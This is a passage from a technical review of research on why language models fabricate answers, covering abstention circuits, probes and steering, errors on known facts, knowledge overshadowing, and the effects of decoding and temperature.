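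Amplifying the commitment-promoting components to a hundred times their normal strength almost eliminated wrongful abstentions. Amplifying the abstention-promoting ones by the same factor left wrongful answers at about 27%, close to the original rate. The researchers take this asymmetry as evidence that the abstention signals are too weak on their own to guarantee abstention. But a component amplified a hundredfold overwhelms the rest of the hidden state and may make the model produce nonsense. Every token outside the list of 17 counts as an answer, so nonsense would nearly always count as one. Amplifying random components to the same degree would show how much of the asymmetry comes from this definition of an answer.

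### A classifier that reads the circuit

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to decide whether a model should answer, with the contributions of the circuit's components as input. Its decisions were right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the model's own margin. A network trained on equally many components from outside the circuit reached 69.4%, about the same as the margin. HaMI, a rival detector that uses whole hidden states, reached 79%.

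Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. The published figures imply that wrongful answers fell only from 30% to about 25% of unanswerable questions. The network's AUROC was also higher than the margin's (0.864 versus 0.782), so the gain did not come only from moving the threshold between answering and abstaining. Adding the contributions into one number seems to lose information the model has computed.

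The network was right on 92% of KUQ questions but on only about 75% of SQuAD 2.0 questions and 77% of MuSiQue questions. KUQ's questions about unsolved problems or the future may be easy to recognize from their wording. The network also beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points on two datasets it was not trained on, but these also tested whether a model could recognize unanswerable questions.

### Faulty questions and missing facts

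The two failures the paper describes in detail are poor examples of fabrication. In one, Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis, which KUQ classes as an open research problem. It replied that data sharing and patient engagement can help. That reply may be overconfident, but it contains no invented specifics. A single MLP block contributed +8.27 to the final margin of +7.94.

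In the other case, a passage reported that many of the Labour party's key figures had lost their seats in the Scottish Parliament, and the question asked whose key figures had returned. Ministral 3 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. This comes close to correcting the question's false premise, but it counts as an error because the model didn't abstain. The circuit's contributions added up to −5.22, while the whole margin was +1.37, so at least in this case, the abstention signal was outweighed by about 6.6 points in favour of answering that came from outside the circuit.

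More importantly, the study covers only unanswerable questions. It leaves out answerable questions that the model gets wrong because it lacks the knowledge, such as the minor botanist's birth year. The features for familiar and unfamiliar names are more relevant to these cases, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether those features act through the same circuit.

Models show a similar gap between recognition and behaviour on impossible tasks. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) gave models tasks such as finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the hidden states separated possible tasks from impossible ones before the reply began. Steering along this direction made models treat tasks as invalid more or less often, depending on the sign and size of the push, while steering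 along random directions had no such effect. The direction was almost unrelated to the one that controls refusals of harmful requests. Du and Hu therefore call this a routing failure, in which the model has a usable signal but its trained refusal mechanism doesn't use it.

### Unsolvable mathematics problems

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tried to separate what a model represents about a problem from the verdict it expresses. They used 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions made by deleting necessary information or adding contradictions. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable in its reply.

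One altered problem is to count the licence plates that have two different letters followed by two different digits, with the added condition that the letters must be the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170. The solvability probe classified the problem as unsolvable, but the verdict probe indicated that the model would treat it as solvable.

The researchers then warned the models that a problem was very likely unsolvable. The table shows how well each probe worked and how often the warning changed only one probe's prediction for an unsolvable problem.

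| Model | AUROC, solvability probe | AUROC, verdict probe | Only the verdict changed | Only solvability changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.66 | 0.84 | 36% | 13% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 | 30% | 9% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.87 | 0.94 | 44% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 55% | 8% |

The warning also made the models abstain more on unsolvable problems while adding few abstentions on solvable ones. Fabricated replies and abstentions differed more on the verdict probe than on the solvability probe. Xiros and colleagues conclude that fabrication mainly reflects a change in how the model expresses solvability, not in what it has recognized.

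Part of this result follows from the method. The verdict probe learns to distinguish replies that attempt a solution from replies that call the problem unsolvable. On unsolvable problems, the first are fabrications and the second are abstentions, so the probe should show a large gap between them. It also reads hidden states from throughout the reply, including any that follow a written verdict. The small change in the solvability probe is more informative, though the probe may have missed real changes in Llama, where its AUROC was only 0.66.

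In reasoning models, the solvability signal was present from the start of the reasoning and stayed fairly steady. The verdict signal began weaker, grew as the model wrote, and was strongest in the final response. This resembles the late decision that Nguyen and colleagues found across a model's layers, but here it develops over a long text.

Steering gave mixed results. In Qwen3 4B Instruct, pushing the hidden states towards "unsolvable" also raised abstentions on solvable problems from 1% to between 60% and 80% at the strongest settings. Xiros and colleagues largely avoided this by steering only at tokens where the solvability probe already indicated a fault. In Gemma and Llama, steering changed the probes' readings but not how often the models abstained.

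### Signals that work for only one task

All these signals concern faults in a question. A signal that an answer is false might be more useful for birth years, but it may differ between tasks. In *LLMs Know More than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that information about whether an answer is correct is concentrated in specific tokens, and that using those tokens makes error detection much better. However, detectors trained on one dataset failed to generalize to others. They conclude that models have several task-dependent representations of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

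A probe may detect errors about film directors but miss errors in arithmetic, which weakens any general claim that a model "knows" it is wrong. The part of the model that chooses between answering and abstaining may also detect some kinds of error and miss others. The model may therefore contain evidence of its error in a form that this part has not learned to use.

Signals about faulty questions seem to transfer more easily. *AbstentionOPSD* trained Qwen3-4B on a single payphone problem, and the model's abstention rate on unanswerable graduate-level science questions nearly tripled to 72.5%. But those questions, like the payphone problem, lacked necessary information, so the result provides little evidence about wrong answers to well-formed questions.

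Orgad and colleagues also found that a model may encode the right answer and still consistently give a wrong one. In such cases the model has both the fact and evidence of its error. Abstaining would prevent the false statement, but the model would still fail to give an answer that it could in principle have given.

### Whether post-training weakened the correction

Post-training could explain why the late correction is weak. Rewards for right answers strengthen whatever leads a model to finish a problem, and if the training problems all have answers, nothing strengthens the components that would stop it. Pretraining could also be responsible. If questions in the corpus are usually followed by answers, the model would tend to answer before post-training began, and post-training would have added too small a correction. The results from Nguyen and colleagues fit both accounts because all ten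 of their models had been through post-training.

*AbstentionOPSD* shows that further training can change how a model uses its signal without changing the signal. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate a copy of itself whose prompt told it to abstain if a question was unanswerable. After ten updates on the payphone problem, the model ignored its own diagnosis in 4.5% of cases, down from 42.7%. A probe for missing information worked almost as well as before, with a mean AUROC of 0.955 rather than 0.957. Correct replies to answerable questions fell only from 90.6% to 87.1%.

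This effect depended on the missing information, since abstention did not improve when the researchers trained on a version that restored the sentence giving the opening rate. Because the starting model was already a post-trained reasoning model, the experiment shows that a little training can repair the link between signal and reply, but it does not show that earlier rewards had damaged that link.

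To find the cause, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after each stage of post-training. The Tülu 3 models, built from the Llama 3.1 base model, allow this comparison because every stage is public. *AbstentionBench* found that these models abstained less after the last stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers. But on questions with missing context, abstention had already dropped sharply during training on example replies, so the rewards can't explain the whole loss. *AbstentionBench* suggests that the examples included too few questions of this kind.

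The missing step is to measure the internal signal and the commit-abstain margin at every stage. The possible results would point to different causes:

| Change between stages | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The probe works as well as before, but late contributions towards abstention shrink after reinforcement learning | That stage weakened the correction |
| The base model already favours answering strongly, and a small correction first appears during training on example replies | Pretraining created the preference, and post-training corrected it too little |
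| The probe itself becomes less accurate | Training damaged the signal |

Even the pattern in the top row wouldn't show that the reward was responsible. To show that, researchers would need to run training twice from the same checkpoint on the same problems, penalizing wrong answers in only one run. They could then copy the late contributions from the earlier checkpoint into the later model as it answers. If the model abstained again, the weakened correction would be a cause of the fabrications and not just a side effect of training.

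The base model makes this comparison harder because it may rarely open a reply with "Unfortunately". A margin built from an assistant's phrases could therefore be large because of style alone. Giving every checkpoint the same prompt, with examples of both answers and abstentions, would reduce this problem.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) traces abstention to individual fine-tuning examples, then compares the effects of deleting those examples, giving them more weight, and rewriting their replies. This method, combined with measurements of the margin, could show whether examples that teach a model to answer also weaken its late correction.

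## False answers about familiar subjects

A model trained on thousands of pages about Barack Obama can still give a false answer to a question about him. If unfamiliar input were necessary for fabrication, every such mistake would involve something the model had not learned. To check this, researchers need to test what the model has learned without relying on the false answer.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

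*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a test, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) developed it further. The researchers showed a model three example questions with correct answers, then asked it a new question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with mild sampling. They counted the fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were. The base models Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B knew about 66% of the answers in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. The researchers left out the 3% to 5% of questions that got both right and wrong answers.

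They then asked the known questions again with a different prompt. Llama had always named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when prompted to be truthful and accurate, it named the Arctic fox. The table shows how often the three models got known facts wrong.

| New prompt | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic requests for help | 3.7–5.2% | 7.1–10.6% |
| An instruction to be truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
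| A request in the voice of some character | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story about a weak student, with typing errors | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three questions with false answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

Random variation probably explains little of this. If the models had wavered on many questions, more of those questions would have had one to five right answers instead of six or none. Odd wording doesn't explain much either, since the story full of typos did only slightly more harm than a plain instruction to be truthful. However, all the new prompts except those with false answers contained one example instead of three, which may account for some of the errors.

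The models also failed on mostly different questions. Any two of them had learned largely the same facts, but their errors on those shared facts overlapped by only 9% to 16%. If something unusual about the questions caused the errors, models trained on similar web text should have failed on many of the same questions.

To check the distinction between known and unknown facts, Simhi and colleagues steered the models towards the hidden states that go with correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known TriviaQA facts and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. The comparison is not a fully independent check, because a model has already answered every known question correctly with an ordinary prompt, and almost any disturbance might bring the right answer back. Steering in random directions would have shown how much of the gain came from the chosen direction.

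A looser test finds accessible knowledge much more often. Kim and colleagues reworded questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B had answered incorrectly, and also varied the instructions and decoding settings. For 62% of the questions, at least one combination produced the right answer. But some of these successes may be luck, since a model guessing at random among twenty possible birth years would be right at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time. Six right answers out of six are much better evidence that a model knows a fact.

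### Certain and wrong

A model can give a wrong answer to a known question even when it is certain. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) and *HACK* measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second most probable one, and how much the meaning of the answer varied across repeated samples. For each measure, both papers used the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers to known questions were on the certain side of the threshold.

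Some of these errors recurred when the prompt changed. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by token probability, the sets of high-certainty errors under two different prompts overlapped by 26% to 41% on average, depending on the model. Equally large random samples of errors overlapped by 5% to 14%.

"Certain" overstates the confidence of some of these answers, because the threshold for Mistral in one test was a probability of only 0.5. Post-training made the problem worse, and about a fifth of the post-trained version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher.

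Even a well-calibrated model could make errors like these. If a model gets 5% of known questions wrong and is certain about a fifth of those answers, only 1% of its answers are both certain and wrong. But a rule that makes the model abstain when it is uncertain will miss these answers, as Simhi and colleagues found when they tried several such rules.

### How a common association displaces a rarer one

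A stronger association can displace a correct one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) named this effect *knowledge overshadowing* in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. When a question sets several conditions, one of them can dominate the answer. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, for instance, a model answered Kim Jong Un, who fits the country but not the profession.

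Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured the effect by training models from scratch on artificial statements. The statements came in pairs of groups that shared most of their tokens but had different endings, much as "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" to "Day". One group had $m$ statements and the other had fewer, $n$. After training, the researchers measured how often a model gave the common ending to the opening of a rare statement. They divided this by how often it completed the common statements correctly, and called the result $R$. It followed the formula

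$$R = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad P = \frac{m}{n}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of the ratio therefore adds the same amount to $R$, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 does as much harm as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The researchers tested ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The relation can't hold indefinitely, because no model can get more than all of the rare statements wrong.

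$R$ also rose with the logarithm of the prompt's length relative to the part that distinguishes the rare statement. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one of the seven tokens specifies a singer rather than any other famous North Korean. $R$ rose with the logarithm of model size too, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to larger models compressing their training data more.

This is good evidence that fabrication does not require unfamiliar input. The test prompts were the openings of statements in the training data, which also contained the right endings. The main experiment used meaningless tokens, but Zhang and colleagues found the same relation when they fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary language. They also checked OLMo against its public training corpus, Dolma, and again found that more frequent knowledge tended to displace less frequent knowledge. None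 of these tests measured abstention.

### Sorting false answers by what produced them

If a familiar association can produce a false answer, the model may compute that answer in much the same way as a true one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* on 12,293 questions from Wikidata about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, used greedy decoding to complete sentences such as "The name of the father of [person] is". The figures below are for Llama.

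The researchers sorted the false answers with an intervention. They stopped attention from carrying information from the person's name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The model then had to complete the sentence without knowing whom it was about. They compared its next-token probabilities before the intervention, $P$, with those after it, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

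$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

A large divergence means the answer depended on the name. Cheang and colleagues called a false answer *associated* if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise.

They illustrate the difference with two false completions. A model that gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace is drawing on a real association, because he and the city often appear together in text. A model that has no information about a Brenda Johnston may give Portland, a plausible birthplace for almost anyone.

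Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated false ones and 7,381 unassociated false ones. Associated answers made up 16% of its false answers, but that share depends on the threshold. Because the threshold is an average, many correct answers presumably fall below it too, so some "unassociated" answers may depend on the name as much as some correct answers do.

Questions about better-known people produced far fewer false answers overall but many more associated errors. Among the least popular people, judged by Wikipedia page views, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Even for famous people, most false answers were unassociated. A model can contain a lot of information about someone but none that helps it name their mother.

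### Why associated errors look like correct recall

When a model recalls a fact correctly, it gathers information at the subject's name, and attention then carries that information to the end of the prompt. Cheang and colleagues found that the model followed the same steps when it made associated errors. The hidden states at the name were about as large as for correct answers, and attention carried about as much information forward. For unassociated errors, the hidden states were roughly 5% smaller in the middle layers, and attention carried less information.

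At the end of the prompt, the hidden states for all the questions were very similar in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, because each hidden state now contained information about a particular person. Among unassociated errors it fell only to about 0.5, because those hidden states contained little information about the person and mostly reflected the prompts' shared wording.

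Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the associated errors for their dependence on attention, so part of this resemblance follows from the method. Altering the hidden states directly, both at the name and at the end of the prompt, is a more independent check. This also changed the model's predictions strongly for correct answers and associated errors, but much less for unassociated errors.

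The researchers then tried to detect each kind of error among correct answers. They trained three probes and also tried two simpler scores.

| Signal | AUROC, associated errors | AUROC, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

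Checking whether repeated samples agreed did no better, with scores of 0.62 and 0.84. The answer's probability and the person's popularity were useless for detecting associated errors, because the model gives "Chicago" as high a probability as a correct answer, and Obama's popularity is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Recall is not truth

These results limit how much the faulty-boundary explanation can account for. A familiarity feature of the kind Ferrando and colleagues found can indicate that a model has information about Obama, and the attention that follows can indicate that the model is retrieving some of it. Neither indicates that the retrieved city is correct. The "known answer" features were also active when a model wrongly attributed a paper to Andrej Karpathy. Calling that a misfire assumes that the features' function is to detect correct answers, but they may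 detect only that the model has information about the subject.

Cheang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the model to abstain worked less well for associated errors than for unassociated ones. They trained one version to abstain on 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it abstained on 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but it abstained about as often on those that had led to associated errors (28%) as on those it had originally answered correctly (29.5%). A second version, trained to abstain on associated errors, abstained on only 33% of new questions of that kind.

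Hidden states may still contain some information about truth. The last-token probe scored 0.69 on associated errors, which is too low to rely on but clearly above chance. Simhi and colleagues trained probes to separate errors on known facts from correct answers, and a probe trained with one kind of prompt worked nearly as well with others. These probes read the hidden state at the end of the answer, when the false answer was already part of the text, so that state may reflect a conflict the model couldn't detect before answering. It is also unclear how many of these errors Cheang and colleagues would class as associated, because Simhi's models could give the right answer, whereas Cheang's had information about the person but may never have learned the father's name.

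The findings also help explain why Orgad and colleagues could detect errors well within one dataset but not across datasets. A dataset full of questions about obscure people produces mostly unassociated errors, and a detector trained on it can score well by recognizing failed recall. Cheang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they mixed the two kinds of error in training, which reduced detection of unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

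### The same process behind useful and false inferences

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that a model's useful and misleading associations come from a single process. If so, developers may not be able to remove the misleading ones and keep the useful ones. Someone who learns that Alice lives in Paris can infer that she probably speaks French. A model makes the same kind of inference, but it also links unrelated facts.

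To show this, they fine-tuned five models on facts about fictitious people, whom they divided into five groups. Everyone in a group shared two facts, such as the city they live in and the language they speak. The training data stated the first fact for everyone but the second for only 20%. They then tested whether each model would infer the second fact for the other 80%. One pairing matched real cities with their languages, another matched cities with the wrong languages, and three more were arbitrary, such as linking a person's country to a programming language.

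The table shows where the answer implied by the pattern ranked among ten candidates, on average. Zero means that it always came first.

| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
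| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Five of the ten candidates are languages, so a model that had learned only that the answer must be a language would average a rank of 2. Most of the results are better than that, some by a wide margin, but Qwen's results for wrong languages and programming languages are worse. As few as four complete examples per group were enough for the models to learn many of the arbitrary links, though less reliably than the real ones, which had probably appeared in their pretraining data.

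Huang and colleagues trace the tendency to how training adjusts attention. In a model with a single attention layer, two matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, determine what information attention passes on. When training adjusted them separately, the model inferred the missing facts. When the researchers merged them into one matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V^\top$, and trained that directly, it did not. With separate matrices, training favours a solution with a small nuclear norm,

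$$\lVert W_O W_V^\top \rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the product. This sum tends to be small when a few shared patterns account for the whole matrix. "People who live in France code in Java" is one such pattern, and it takes less to represent than a separate entry for each person. Nothing in this preference depends on whether the link makes sense.

"Hallucination" is a slightly unfair word for some of these inferences. Every complete example in the training data supported the link between France and Java, so the model's guess was reasonable. The guess becomes a fabrication when the model states it as fact. The experiment measured which answer the model preferred and did not let it abstain.

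### Whether rare combinations save the distribution-shift explanation

A defender of the distribution-shift explanation can reply that the training text may mention Obama often but seldom together with his birthplace, so a question about where he was born is still out of distribution. The altered surgeon riddle raised a similar problem because it combined familiar parts in an unfamiliar way.

This defence doesn't work for the facts in Simhi's experiments, because a model that gives the right answer six times out of six has evidently learned the combination. It also fails if shift is measured by distance in the hidden states, because the hidden states for associated errors overlap with those for correct answers, which makes the questions in-distribution. In Huang's experiment, the fine-tuning data contained none of the tested combinations of person and second fact, so their absence can't explain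 why only some inferences were sensible.

The defence could still be right about some of the errors in Cheang's data. To test it, researchers would need to count how many passages in the training corpus connect the person with the true answer, $n$, and how many connect the person with the strongest rival, $m$. They would have to choose the rival from the counts before seeing what the model answers. If rarity causes the errors, the absolute count $n$ should predict them. If overshadowing does, the ratio $m/n$ should. Two hypothetical questions show how the predictions differ:

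| | True answer, $n$ | Rival answer, $m$ | Ratio | If rarity is the cause | If overshadowing is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20:1 | Few errors | Many errors |
| Question B | 10 | 10 | 1:1 | Many errors | Fewer errors |

Researchers can make such counts for OLMo because its corpus is public. Existing experiments don't fully separate the two causes, because a high ratio can also result from a low count for the true answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* kept the number of sentences about each person fixed, so strengthening one association weakened the other. A cleaner experiment would hold $n$ constant and add only passages about the rival. If errors then increased, the rarity of the true combination could not explain the increase.

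Fabrication therefore doesn't require an unfamiliar question, unless "unfamiliar" means any question that a model gets wrong. Unfamiliarity is still consistent with most of the errors that Cheang and colleagues collected. The weak, similar hidden states behind unassociated errors are close to what Kang and colleagues would expect when a network falls back on a default.

### When models should abstain on familiar subjects

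If models learn to abstain by default on unfamiliar input, that default should not apply to questions that lead to associated errors. If those questions are instead out-of-distribution because of a rare combination, the model should abstain on them more often than on questions it had answered correctly. It did not do so in Cheang's first fine-tuning experiment, which fits the first prediction.

The boundary explanation also predicts few abstentions, because the subject is familiar and recall succeeds. Turning down the familiarity signal should make the model abstain more, but as much on questions it would have answered correctly as on those where it would have made associated errors.

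The rewarded-guessing explanation predicts that penalizing wrong answers will make models abstain when their confidence is low. This should prevent many unassociated errors but do little about errors made with high confidence. A model that gives a false answer a 95% chance of being right should still answer when the penalty for an error is nine points. The answer's probability didn't distinguish associated errors from correct answers at all, so a penalty strict enough to stop associated errors would also stop a similar share of correct answers.

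Random sampling can't be the main cause of these errors, because both Cheang's false answers and Simhi's errors on known facts appeared under greedy decoding.

There is little direct evidence on how permission to abstain affects errors of this kind. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", the share of errors that no rewording could correct, and that the model never hedged, fell from 36% to 4%. However, a question left that group if the model expressed uncertainty in even one of the many combinations. The share that some rewording could correct rose from 62% to 64%, but it could not have fallen, because one correct answer puts a question in that group however often the model abstains. A better test would put Simhi's known questions to a post-trained model, announce a penalty for wrong answers, and count how many of the errors it makes with certainty turn into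 abstentions.

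## What decoding adds

A language model computes probabilities, and a separate procedure, the sampler, uses them to pick the words. Some people conclude that fabrication starts in the sampler. In a Hacker News discussion of the 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues, the commenter kingstnap wrote, "The model head doesn't hallucinate. The sampler does." (The head is the last layer, which produces the next-token probabilities.) On this view, a model that has never learned someone's birthday correctly represents its uncertainty by giving every date the same probability, and the fabrication happens when the sampler picks one false date.

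### An even spread over 365 dates

If the model does spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, almost any date it prints will be wrong, and changing the temperature can't help. Temperature $T$ divides each token's score $z_v$ before the scores become probabilities, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets out:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/T)}$$

A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and greedy decoding is the limit as $T$ approaches zero. If the candidate dates have equal scores, they remain equally likely at any temperature above zero, and greedy decoding still picks one of them by breaking the tie.

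The commenter is right that a single printed date hides how little supported it. But the even spread only describes which date the model would give if it gave one. The probability of a particular date $d$ is a product:

$$p(d) = p(\text{answer}) \times p(d \mid \text{answer})$$

The probability that a model gives a particular date is the probability that it gives any date at all, multiplied by the probability of that date given that it gives one. An even spread across dates is a property of the second factor. The probability of "I don't know" depends on the first, which can be close to 1 however evenly the dates are spread.

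Temperature matters when the choice between answering and abstaining is close. The table shows how often a model would give a date if it had exactly two possible first tokens, one beginning a date and the other beginning "I don't know", and the first token determined whether it answered.

| Model's probability of answering | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100% | over 99% | 98% | 88% |
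| 60% | 100% | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| 40% | 0% | 31% | 40% | 45% |

Lowering the temperature therefore increases fabrication in a model that leans towards answering and reduces it in one that leans towards abstaining.

Greedy decoding also doesn't always find the most probable reply. In the middle row, "I don't know" has a probability of 40%, over 240 times the 0.16% for each date. Greedy decoding misses it because all the dates share an opening, and their combined probability is higher at the first step. A decoder that compared whole replies would choose "I don't know", so better decoding could make the reply reflect the model's ignorance in this case. It would still produce a wrong date if the model put 50% on that date, and it would not prevent the high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues found.

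### Experiments with temperature

The models that Nguyen and colleagues tested still often answered unanswerable questions under greedy decoding. If random sampling caused most fabrications, greedy decoding should have prevented most of them.

Direct comparisons also find that temperature has little effect on short answers. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-4-31B, on 1,094 questions about obscure knowledge at temperatures of 0 and 1. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

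Omar, Sorin, Collins and Klang (2025) measured fabrication more directly. They planted one invented detail, such as a laboratory test, in each of 300 medical case descriptions and recorded whether models elaborated on it. Changing the temperature brought no significant improvement. The models were evidently able to fabricate less, though, since a cautionary prompt cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

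Other decoding methods make small differences too. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) tested a small model that answers questions about images and found a hallucination rate of 34% with greedy decoding, compared with 35% and 38% for two sampling methods.

Some evidence suggests that temperature does matter. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) notes that higher temperatures typically produce more false answers. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of molecules became less factually consistent as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Sampling has many more chances to pick a poor token in a long text than in a one-word answer, so temperature may matter more for long texts.

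Abstention also seems fairly stable. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave models true-or-false logic problems with "Unknown" as a third option. Every problem had an answer, but three commercial models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased abstention by at most 7.4 percentage points in the models whose temperature they could adjust. When they repeated the problems on which a model had abstained, it abstained in all three new runs only 66% of the time, so chance still decided some cases.

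Ling and colleagues measured needless abstention, which may respond to temperature differently from abstention on questions a model can't answer. Studies of false answers often don't separate them from abstentions. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025), for example, puts both under one label because its aim is to find correct answers. It also counts phrases such as "don't know", but these often occur in a model's reasoning before it gives an answer, so the count overstates abstention. A better test would take questions the model has repeatedly failed to answer, vary only the temperature, and report the conditional fabrication rate.

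### Decoding methods designed to improve accuracy

Early attempts to reduce fabrication through decoding assumed that the model gave the truth a higher probability but the software picked the wrong token. Factual-nucleus sampling, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2022, modifies nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share. The modified version shrinks that share as a sentence progresses, on the theory that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. This can stop an improbable token from leading the rest of a sentence into error, but it can't supply a missing fact or make an improbable abstention probable.

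DoLa, from 2023, compares a model's layers. Its developers reasoned that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers, so a token whose probability rises sharply towards the end is more likely to be true. DoLa scores each sufficiently probable token $x$ by

$$\log \frac{q_L(x)}{q_P(x)}$$

where $q_L$ is its probability at the final layer and $q_P$ its probability at an earlier one. Suppose "Chicago" rises from 20% to 50% as Obama's birthplace while "Honolulu" rises from 2% to 40%. Greedy decoding picks Chicago, but DoLa picks Honolulu, whose probability has grown twentyfold.

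The method worked well on the first Llama models, but Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found in *Steering off Course* that the benefit rarely carried over to other models. They tested ten models on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, using the best settings they found for each. Accuracy rose from 26% to 32% for Llama 1 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B. It didn't change for five of the other models and fell for three. The probabilities of right and wrong answers began to rise at the same layer, so comparing layers did little to separate them.

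*PruneCD* (2025) adds a reason for the weak results on newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early-layer predictions that DoLa used had an average entropy of 11.75. Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread, and if this figure uses natural logarithms, it is almost exactly the entropy of an even spread over the model's roughly 128,000 tokens. This means DoLa divides every final probability by nearly the same number. The order of the tokens stays the same, so DoLa picks the same token as greedy decoding.

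Comparing layers is no better at correcting confident errors. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested 24 settings on 200 confident wrong answers and 200 confident right ones. Among settings that preserved at least 97% of the right answers, the best corrected only two to four more answers than they made wrong. These methods can re-rank candidates that are already plausible under the model, but in most cases the ranking of layers doesn't indicate which candidate is true.

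### How one false statement leads to others

Decoding also contributes to fabrication in a way that doesn't depend on randomness. The model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its input for the next. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied the consequences with greedy decoding. They tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities.

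The models nearly always answered "Yes" or "No" first and then justified the answer, although the prime-number and flight questions take several steps to work out. GPT-4 wrongly replied that 9677 is not prime and supported this with the false claim that it equals 13 × 745. In a new conversation, it correctly replied that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%. When Zhang and colleagues asked about the false supporting claims separately, GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. Every claim in this check was false, so a tendency to answer "No" could have inflated the rejection rates. Even so, many of the false claims can't have come from missing knowledge, because the same model rejected them when its earlier mistake wasn't in the input.

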